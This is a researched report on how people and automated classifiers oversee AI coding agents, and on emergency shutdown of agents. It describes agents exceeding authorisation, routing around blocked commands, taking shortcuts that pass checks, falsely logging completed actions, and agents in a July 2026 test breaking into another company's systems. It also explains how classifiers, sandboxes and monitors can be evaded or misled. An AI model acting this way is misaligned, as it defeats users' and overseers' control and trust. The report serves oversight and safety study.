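Anthropic commissioned the experiment, chose the measure and makes the classifier that outperformed the testers. The testers also had little at stake. A developer who sees her own company's customer database named in a delete command has a reason to care and a warning that a stranger to the project would miss. The testers may have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them, but probably not enough to offset this. The rate for developers on their own projects is therefore likely to be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the classifier.

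The design also favoured the classifier because the danger was visible in the text of the command. The reported results cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%, and the catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4% helps only partly, since it comes from its own employees' work and an earlier version.

The experiment measured approval, but the user's role in auto mode is to interrupt. It supports using a classifier in place of a tired person approving commands. It provides no evidence that someone watching without approving each command would notice the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier let through, and the result of 6 out of 116 is discouraging.

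A comparison of real sessions is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task, and a model graded the harm. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk in an ordinary session.

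Users were much less passive about the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them compared with 3% of single actions. This gap overstates the difference in vigilance. Rejecting an action is usually a veto, but rejecting a plan is also the normal way to improve it, so it is often steering. One of the choices on the screen is to keep planning and tell Claude what to change.

The two requests also differ in what they show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, while the usual approval prompt is a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script. A person can judge whether a plan fits what she wanted without knowing what a script contains.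 It therefore makes sense to ask people about plans and leave most single commands to software, provided the software can tell what the commands do.

### Tests by outsiders

An independent study found that auto mode often lets a coding agent exceed what the user authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode soon after its release with 128 requests that left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. The agent responded with 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

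Part of the problem was that the classifier did not review every action. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier. When the usual command for a clean-up task was unavailable, the agent edited the underlying files instead and got the same effect. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions among the 160 it reviewed, and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their deliberately ambiguous tasks differ from ordinary traffic, so their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. It suggests that the classifier is weakest where the user's instructions are vague, which is also where a careful user would be most useful, because she knows what she meant.

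*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines harm that isn't visible in the command itself. Programmers often type "make clean && make" to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. What the first half deletes depends on a separate file in the project, and may be only temporary files or the source code and its entire history. A person or model who reviews only the command cannot tell which it will delete.

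The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, each with a twin in which the same tool was harmless. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, then gives a list of what changed to a model that approves or blocks the command. Harm fell to 6.9%. Caper was not merely stricter, since it blocked only 2% of the harmless twins in this set-up.

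Both the agent and the classifier in these tests ran on other companies' models, so the figures are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells. The cause identified in the tests would affect a human reviewer just as much, and the remedy might help one just as much. A reviewer needs far less expertise and attention to understand a prompt reading "this will delete your source code" than to understand the command itself. But Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the sealed copy, such as a message to another server, and a malicious tool might detect the trial run and act harmlessly until it is over.

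Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other content. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the auto mode result.

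Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about the security of such tools, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He wants more independent confirmation of the claims about hijacking. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running a test, using a download tool that steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch this, which is the same weakness that Wu and colleagues measured.

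### Codex puts the gate at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the company's coding agent, Codex. In the usual setting, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. Approval requests go to the user by default, but the user can send them to a separate reviewing agent, a mode OpenAI calls Auto-review.

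*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for the other 720. The reviewing agent approved 713 of these and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

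Unlike a reviewer, a sandbox can contain a command without interpreting it. If the network is off, a script that tries to send out a password fails regardless of its name. But Auto-review does not check actions inside the sandbox, much as Claude Code's classifier does not check most edits in the project folder. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives an example of what can go wrong. The agent could alter a locally installed code-formatting tool, which the user's editor could then run outside the sandbox the next time the user saves a file.

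In artificial tests of an overeager agent, Auto-review caught 90.3% of the actions it should have denied. Trębacz and colleagues say it offers no guarantee and does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could word a request to look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### When a block becomes a direction

When a coding agent's action is blocked, the agent receives a new instruction along with the refusal, unlike trading programs during an automatic market halt. Claude Code's agent is told to find a safer path and not to work around the block. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex receives much the same instruction and is also told to stop and ask the user if no materially safer alternative exists.

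There is a good case that this still only stops the agent. The classifier doesn't choose the agent's next step or change the user's goal. After every block the agent gets the same instruction, which people wrote in advance. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The block held Claude to what the person had asked for.

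The opposing argument is that the classifier acts on the user's behalf, which a firm's trading limit does not. Anthropic describes the classifier as a substitute for a human approver, and it has to judge what the user would have wanted. Its refusals also change what the agent does next. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, Caper blocked a database update because the database had shrunk and there was no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the task required. The user had ordered neither step, and the agent took both in response to an explanation that a program had written.

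The information in a refusal seems the best basis for distinguishing an automatic stop from automated steering. In most Claude Code sessions, the agent is told only which rule it broke, such as the one against sending data outside. That is an automatic stop, even though the agent then looks for another route. A reason written for the particular case can imply what the reviewer would accept, and in that case a program is steering the agent. Codex passes its reviewer's reasons to the agent, and Trębacz and colleagues write that a rejection "does not merely say no". By this standard, Auto-review does some automated steering, but it is mild because it can change only how the agent pursues a goal that the user set.

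Another part of auto mode is closer to steering than the classifier is. A separate program scans what the agent reads, and if a web page seems to contain hidden instructions, it adds a warning to distrust the page and return to the user's request. The program works entirely by changing what the agent will do, without blocking anything. Few users would object, which suggests that a ban on all automated steering would exclude some useful protections along with the risky kinds of steering.

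### What lasts after the user has decided

A user's interruption normally affects the current task, but an instruction she gives during it can last longer. If she tells Claude "don't push" (don't send changes to the shared copy of the code), the classifier blocks such attempts until she lifts the ban. The classifier finds the ban in the conversation each time, since it is not stored as a rule, and the instruction may be lost when the software condenses the history of a long session. The user has to write a rule in the settings to guarantee the block.

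Permissions are narrower. To allow a blocked action, the user has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, and her approval normally covers only that action. This fits the ban on standing rules, but the classifier does not always apply this limit. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Sometimes it treated her earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one.

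People also turn individual approvals into a standing permission themselves when they click "don't ask again". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers not to infer a standing permission from repeated approval. The testers' results support the warning, because a program that learned from their clicks would have allowed 86% of the dangerous commands.

The user can also sometimes overrule the reviewer. When Auto-review denies an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewing agent then takes her approval into account, but can still refuse if its policy does not let users override that kind of denial. Claude Code similarly blocks some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user approves them in auto mode. To carry out one of these, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

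## Studies of people who supervise AI agents

The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test had the authority to refuse them, but each prompt showed them little more than the command. Several studies from 2026 examine what a person needs to see and know for an intervention to help.

### A laboratory that checks its agents' methods

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) divide effective oversight into four components. A supervisor needs adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. Yet in the agent products they observed, developers mostly provided ways to intervene and neglected to help supervisors understand the system and observe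 its actions, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

Passi and Singh draw their evidence from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks. They describe individual cases and do not report how many people took part, so the fieldwork shows how supervision can fail but not how often.

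In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare their speed when a small nearby light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's method is to calculate each fly's average speed in both conditions and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. They caught it because they knew the correct method and were willing to question a correct answer. If they had checked only the number, they might have trusted the agent with another group of flies, where the one it picked could have been unusually slow.

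Another task was to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, plots the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so if the lines do not alternate, something has gone wrong. A researcher can see this at a glance, without reading any code. But the plot does not reveal every error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label to the wrong video frame, and the lines will still alternate.

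Passi and Singh present the plot as an example of real-time monitoring, but the team does not watch its agents continuously and examines the records after each run. The case identifies a cue that would help a live supervisor but does not show anyone using it to stop an agent in time.

The team uses "steering" for what people do before a run, such as setting limits and writing instructions. Its members disagreed about how much of the scientific method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and left it to guess the rest. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps and helper code, which risked giving the agent the solution it was supposed to find. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run. People who use agents for ordinary work can include as much of the solution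 as they like, but a prompt detailed enough to prevent every mistake may take as long to write as the task would take to do.

If nobody in the laboratory intervenes, the agent finishes and its score stands. The researchers seldom need to stop a run, because they instruct the agent beforehand and can reject its result afterwards. Rejecting a result affects only that run, while rewriting a prompt also affects later ones. People do this rewriting themselves, and no program redirects the agents for them. Supervising agents is also easier in a laboratory because a researcher can spend an afternoon reviewing the record of a run without any harm in the meantime.

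### A two-line summary and the full record

Most supervisors have less time. Suppose an agent asks a supervisor to approve the purchase of annual aquarium passes for a family with two adults and two small children, who plan to visit four times. The prices here are invented. She first sees a two-line summary:

> Four visits with daily tickets would cost $440. Annual passes cost $340.
> Buying the passes will save $100.

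The subtraction is correct and the purchase seems sensible, so she is likely to approve it. The full record of the same action contains these steps:

1. Found an adult ticket price of $40.
2. Found no price for the five-year-old and estimated $30.
3. Counted the two-year-old as free.
4. Left the box for local residents unticked.
5. Calculated 4 × (2 × $40 + $30) = $440.

The supervisor knows that the family lives nearby. She looks up the residents' prices, which are $30 for an adult and $10 for the older child:

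4 × (2 × $30 + $10) = $280

The passes would therefore cost the family $60 more than daily tickets. She could not have learned this from the summary, because the agent's errors were in its assumptions, not its arithmetic.

Real records are usually much longer than five steps. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents worked together to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, or half an hour of reading at 240 words a minute. That may be acceptable for an audit, but it is far too slow for approving a purchase. Many companies keep records short by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

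The supervisor needed only steps 2 and 4. A display that highlighted the agent's assumptions could have shown her those steps in a few seconds.

### Displays that help people find errors

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and lists its plan and actions alongside screenshots.

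In the first study, participants used the agent with its normal display. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at a version of the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find, and only three of those participants noticed. Even a full record doesn't help if the agent has recorded something that did not happen. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza and some side dishes, believed the agent's log when it listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

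The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. One was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. Another, the citation display, was a short explanation with links to screenshots. The third was a specification, which listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
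|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who saw the specification did best but took longest. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. However, participants' explanations suggest that the display also mattered, since those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it can show a sensible series of steps without showing that the agent carried out one of them badly.

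For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full record and compared this new interface with the normal display. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the normal one. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the new interface and 73% with the normal one.

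Judging from the published averages, participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the normal display. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the normal one (3.6). With so few people, the time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only just large enough to be hard to dismiss as chance.

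The interface probably caused the false confidence by repeating the agent's own claims. The researchers prepared the lists by hand but based them on the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. A tick would be more reliable if it came from a check that did not depend on the agent's account.

### Knowing what to look for

Good evidence helps only people who can interpret it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

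They found and repaired 28 of 71 such faults. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they made at least one check beyond the required tests, so they had not simply accepted the agent's work, but many of these checks could not have revealed the fault.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this fault. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Across all the tasks, participants obtained evidence that exposed the fault in 35 cases, but in five of these they did not recognise what it meant.

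People who rated themselves advanced programmers repaired 57% of the hidden faults, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. The advanced group had only seven people and the beginner group six, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect on the repair rate. This suggests that supervisors most need to know the work itself, and that practice in using agents does not replace that knowledge.

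### What interfaces can and cannot repair

An interface can also affect whether people are willing to keep supervising. Faas and colleagues changed the one used by their eight statistics tutors in the ninth week of the three-month study, after holding a workshop on what the tutors found difficult. The tutors could now:

- choose which conversations to review, for example by length;
- save a conversation for later;
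- share one with the other tutors;
- receive comments on their feedback;
- send a message to a student.

The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, as described in the first section, so that tutors could experience a change based on their feedback.

The tutors most valued choosing their own conversations, which made the work less monotonous, and sharing conversations with one another. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. But seven also rated the work as no more connected to other people than before, or less connected, even though they had praised the sharing feature in discussion. Faas and colleagues suggest that a little contact made the tutors notice how much contact was missing. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study measured how they experienced the work, not how many of the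 assistant's errors they found.

The tutors had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave, and no interface could have supplied one. One tutor realised they had treated something as a fault in one conversation and its opposite as a fault in another. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but someone with authority over the course has to decide what counts as a mistake. The same difficulty arose in the aquarium task, where prices varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the maximum and one the weekend price.

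### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In these studies, a supervisor's own knowledge matters at least as much as the display. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually destroys that knowledge ("oversight degrades the overseer"). The psychologist Bainbridge first made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators of industrial plants and aircraft.

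Bainbridge described designers who automate a process because they consider people unreliable. They cannot automate everything, so they leave the operator whatever remains, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people lose skills they do not use. An operator who once controlled the plant smoothly may handle it like a beginner after months of watching. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong and he needs more skill than usual.

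Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Researchers now call this understanding situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what matters in a system's present state. Someone who has only been watching for alarms has little of it and cannot acquire it in a few seconds.

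Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the company installed it because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person can. Operators get less practice as automation improves, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

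Mitchell and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents. A user who delegates a task does less of the thinking that would help her judge the result, and as the agent improves, she has fewer reasons to look closely. New users may never learn the task well enough to judge the agent's work. Bainbridge had a similar worry about automated plants, whose first operators had once run them by hand but whose next generation would not have those skills.

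### What researchers have measured with agents

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiments. The evidence is stronger for some parts of their argument than for others.

| Claim | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors miss errors and remain confident | Measured by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and by Dissanayake and colleagues | Studies of older automation |
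| Attention declines within a session | Measured in Anthropic's experiment with testers | Experiments on watching displays |
| Supervisors rely on shortcuts | Developers' own accounts | Studies of chatbot users |
| Supervisors lose skill over months or years | Users' own accounts | Industrial plants; essay writing with chatbots |

The developers' accounts of shortcuts come from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which draws on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment shows why this is dangerous, since the tests caught none of the hidden faults.

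The last row has the weakest evidence, although it is central to the argument. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with a chatbot differs from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity does not measure skill. To test directly whether supervising agents reduces skill, researchers would have to measure how well supervisors do a task unaided before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with a similar group who kept doing the task themselves. None of the studies described here did this. It is still reasonable to expect loss of skill, because Bainbridge's explanation depends on lack of practice, not on the type of machine.

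### Whether people and agents do better together

*AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), on a data-science competition, seems to contradict this pessimism. It concludes that people working with AI did better than people or AI alone. In the successful entries, agents loaded data and wrote routine code, while people chose which models to compare and interpreted the results.

Both findings could be true. The competitors directed each round of work, so they practised the judgment they needed, unlike a supervisor who mainly clicks to approve. A competition may also end long before anyone's skills decline.

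Broader evidence is less favourable to joint work. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) combines the results of many experiments on people working with AI. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored on average 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose a person scores 60 on a test and an AI scores 80, with a standard deviation of 10. The average loss would put the pair at 76.5, above the person's score but below the AI's.

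*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 106 experiments, in which collaboration between people and AI was more beneficial when the person started out better than the AI. When the AI was already better, human involvement frequently lowered performance. As agents improve, they will start out better than the person on more tasks.

In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions with teams of AI agents and simulated people. Adding team members could lower performance when nobody coordinated the work, while combining a shared memory with approval gates improved it. But simulated approvers do not get tired or bored, so the result is weak evidence of how well the gates would work with real people.

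Average scores also don't fully measure a supervisor's value. A person who slightly lowers an agent's average score may still be worth having if she prevents one disastrous action a year. To do that, she has to recognise a rare event, which Bainbridge thought people would be least prepared to do.

### Remedies and their limits

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. Developers can add friction at important moments, for example by having the supervisor record her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation. They can also reserve her attention for decisions that need judgment and let her review related actions together. Employers can train supervisors, schedule breaks and rotations, and have supervisors regularly do the work without AI. They can also make sure that whoever approves an action does not benefit from approving it. The last group involves monitoring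 the supervisor, for example by tracking whether she approves actions faster as they become more complex.

They accept that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse to judge performance. They partly accept the objection that better tools would solve the problem, but reply that no tool can make up for tiredness or a lack of expertise. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This last claim is a prediction, and people may well adapt to some of the ways agents behave, although the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study who had used agents most were no better at finding faults.

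One proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the supervisor catches them. Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because she thought the operator would stop trusting the computer. An employer could reduce this problem by telling the supervisor afterwards which errors were planted.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results give some support to planting errors. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden faults they repaired rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the rise. But the alertness may not last. Participants repaired 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. If it holds, an employer would have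 to plant errors often. In the refund shop, one false request in every 30 would take 3 of the supervisor's 90 checks an hour, and the shop would have to make sure it never paid a false request she approved by mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that a program could alert the supervisor when it detects signs that her attention is failing, or that an agent could adapt to her behaviour. An alert leaves the decision with her, but an agent that requested fewer approvals when she was tired would conflict with the ban on standing rules.

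Bainbridge's remedies included letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She did not think practice would be enough for every failure. She argued that the system should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap, and that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the system.

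## Emergency shutdown of many agents at once

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, as it usually is for one program on one computer. A group of AI agents is harder to shut down, because much of the work they start runs on other companies' computers and continues without them. Plans for emergency shutdown became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents went beyond their limits during a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems.

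### An invoice system stopped partway

Suppose a company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. The first reads invoices and drafts payments in the accounting system, the second approves drafts that match the company's orders, and the third sends approved payments to the bank. At 10:00, a faulty update makes the first agent draft payments for invoices the company paid last month. The second agent approves them because each one matches a genuine order. The agents process six of these £1,000 payments a minute until a finance employee notices and presses stop at 10:20.

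By then the agents have drafted 120 wrong payments:

| State of the payment at 10:20 | Payments | Effect of stopping the agents | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted and approved | 30 | The third agent doesn't send them | Delete them |
| Sent to the bank but not settled | 50 | None | Ask the bank to cancel them |
| Settled | 40 | None | Ask the suppliers for the money back |

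Pressing stop holds back £30,000 of the £120,000. An opinion article in Gulf News uses a similar example and says the business would have to check whether a payment was pending, completed or still possible to stop. These checks take time. If the bank is settling ten payments a minute and the employee needs three minutes to reach someone there, 30 more payments settle and the bank can cancel only 20. The company then has to ask its suppliers to return £70,000. If the employee could have frozen outgoing payments at the bank herself, that amount would have been £30,000 lower, although the agents would not have stopped any sooner.

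If the accounting system automatically sends all approved payments at 5 p.m., it will also send the 30 drafts unless someone deletes them first.

Agents can also start other agents. Suppose the first agent had passed some of the old invoices to two sub-agents, along with the access key the bank requires from any program sending it payments. The stop button acts only on the three agents on the employee's screen, so the sub-agents keep working. If each sends one payment a minute and the key is valid until 6 p.m., they can make another 920 payments if there are enough old invoices. With a key that expired after 15 minutes, they could make 30 at most. The bank could also revoke the key, which would block every program using it, including any the company doesn't know about.

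A sudden stop can create errors. If the third agent has sent a payment but not yet marked it as paid, it will send the payment again when staff restart it. Stopping the agents also doesn't undo their earlier changes. If the first agent replaced suppliers' bank details with those on last month's invoices, and one supplier has since changed banks, the company will send its next genuine payment to the old account. The company therefore needs to decide in advance who may approve a restart, as well as who may press stop.

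### What the NCSC advises

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agency is working on formal guidance to replace it.

In *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, Turner reports the NCSC's advice that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt its agents immediately once anyone detects or reports an incident. Because stopping the agents' own processes may not be enough, the NCSC also recommends controls that quickly restrict the agents' network access and interrupt their connection to the AI model.

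Cutting the connection to the model works because an agent is a fairly simple program that sends the model a description of the situation and carries out the reply. Without replies, it cannot choose a next step. If the sub-agents in the invoice example use the same connection, they stop too, even though they don't appear on the employee's screen. A script that an agent has already started can still run to the end without the model, so the company also needs to restrict network access. Neither measure recalls the 50 payments at the bank. Staff also need their own connection to the bank, because cutting off the agents could otherwise prevent staff from cancelling payments.

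Several of the NCSC's other recommendations would make a stop more effective. It advises organisations to:

- make named people or groups responsible for what agents do;
- monitor agents in near real time and protect the logs from alteration;
- give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs;
- make access keys expire as soon as is practical.

The NCSC also suggests that a proxy, an intermediary program, could add the key to each request so that the agent never holds it. In the invoice example, the first agent would then have had no key to pass on, and staff could have blocked all its sub-agents by shutting down the proxy.

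The only speed Turner reports is "immediately". On testing, the NCSC advises organisations to check their sandbox configurations regularly. They may also want to run agents only during office hours at first, adding nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. These measures are sensible, but an organisation can take all of them without ever rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

### What California is considering

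California's proposals concern the companies that develop the most advanced models, known as frontier models. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, directed a state agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November on possible changes to the law. One possible change was to require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with ongoing checks by an independent organisation that it works. The order did not define the switch, name who would use it or set a time for it to take effect.

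The order did not require companies to install anything. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that in 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

The agency's report went beyond the order's question about a switch. It recommends that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the state's power as a response to companies that refuse to contain a system themselves. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut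 their models down.

| Document | Who should be able to stop what | How fast | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC advice, August 2026 | An organisation, its own agents | Immediately | Regular checks of the sandbox |
| California order, September 2026 | Unspecified; asks about a kill switch for frontier models | Unspecified | Ongoing independent verification |
| California recommendations, November 2026 | Developers, their models; the state, by order | Immediately, for a state order | Verified protocols and a demonstration by the developer |

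UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposed power that the state does not currently have. To issue an order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measures sufficient to remove the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate.

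A state order may be too slow for harm that develops within minutes, because officials need time to gather compelling evidence. It is better suited to a danger that lasts for days while a company refuses to act.

An organisation that follows the NCSC's advice stops its own agents, whereas a developer that shuts down a model under California's proposals stops every customer's agents that depend on it, including ones in the middle of a payment or a hospital booking. The requirement to use the least restrictive measures is therefore important, since a developer might be able to remove the threat by cutting off one customer or one tool. A shutdown can also miss some copies of a model. Gulf News notes that a provider's control over its own service does not automatically extend to versions that other people run independently.

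### A fast button and a slow alarm

A kill switch shortens the time it takes to stop agents, but not the time it takes people to notice that something is wrong, which can be far longer. California's order refers to AI agents that worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, including the July attack, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. If an intrusion has gone unnoticed for months, shutting the agents down in a second rather than an hour makes little difference.

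OpenAI now has a rule for its most severe monitoring alerts. According to Gulf News, staff should pause the relevant activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This reverses the usual veto window by making the pause the default, which is better in an emergency because a confused or overloaded responder doesn't have to prove that anything is wrong.

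If the agents keep working while the responders investigate, even half an hour is long enough for the invoice agents, at six payments a minute, to make another 180 wrong payments worth £180,000. The company could instead pause the agents as soon as the alert arrives and use the half hour to decide whether to restart them. It would lose some working time to false alarms, but that seems acceptable for severe alerts, which should be rare.

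### Slowing the agents down

A company can give its staff more time by limiting how fast its agents act. If the invoice agents could make only one payment a minute, they would have drafted 20 wrong payments by 10:20 instead of 120. But the limit also slows correct payments. A company with 1,000 invoices a day would need 16 hours and 40 minutes to pay them, compared with 2 hours and 47 minutes at full speed.

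The limit should also apply to the bank account rather than to each agent. If each agent may make one payment a minute, an agent that starts two sub-agents triples the total. To defend against hostile agents, the NCSC advises organisations to cap the rate of requests from each account, access token and logged-in session, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. A company could apply the same kind of cap to its own agents.

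Slowing the agents still leaves a person to notice the fault, understand it and press stop. It works best for the few irreversible actions, where a delay does little harm compared with a mistake.

### Letting a program trigger the stop

A program can react much sooner than a person. Suppose the company's software halts all payments after five consecutive payments that each repeat the supplier and amount of an earlier one. It would stop the faulty invoice agents in under a minute, with a loss of at most £5,000. However, it would also halt payments if five suppliers with fixed monthly fees happened to be paid in a row, and it would not stop a fault its designers had not foreseen, such as genuine invoices with the wrong bank details.

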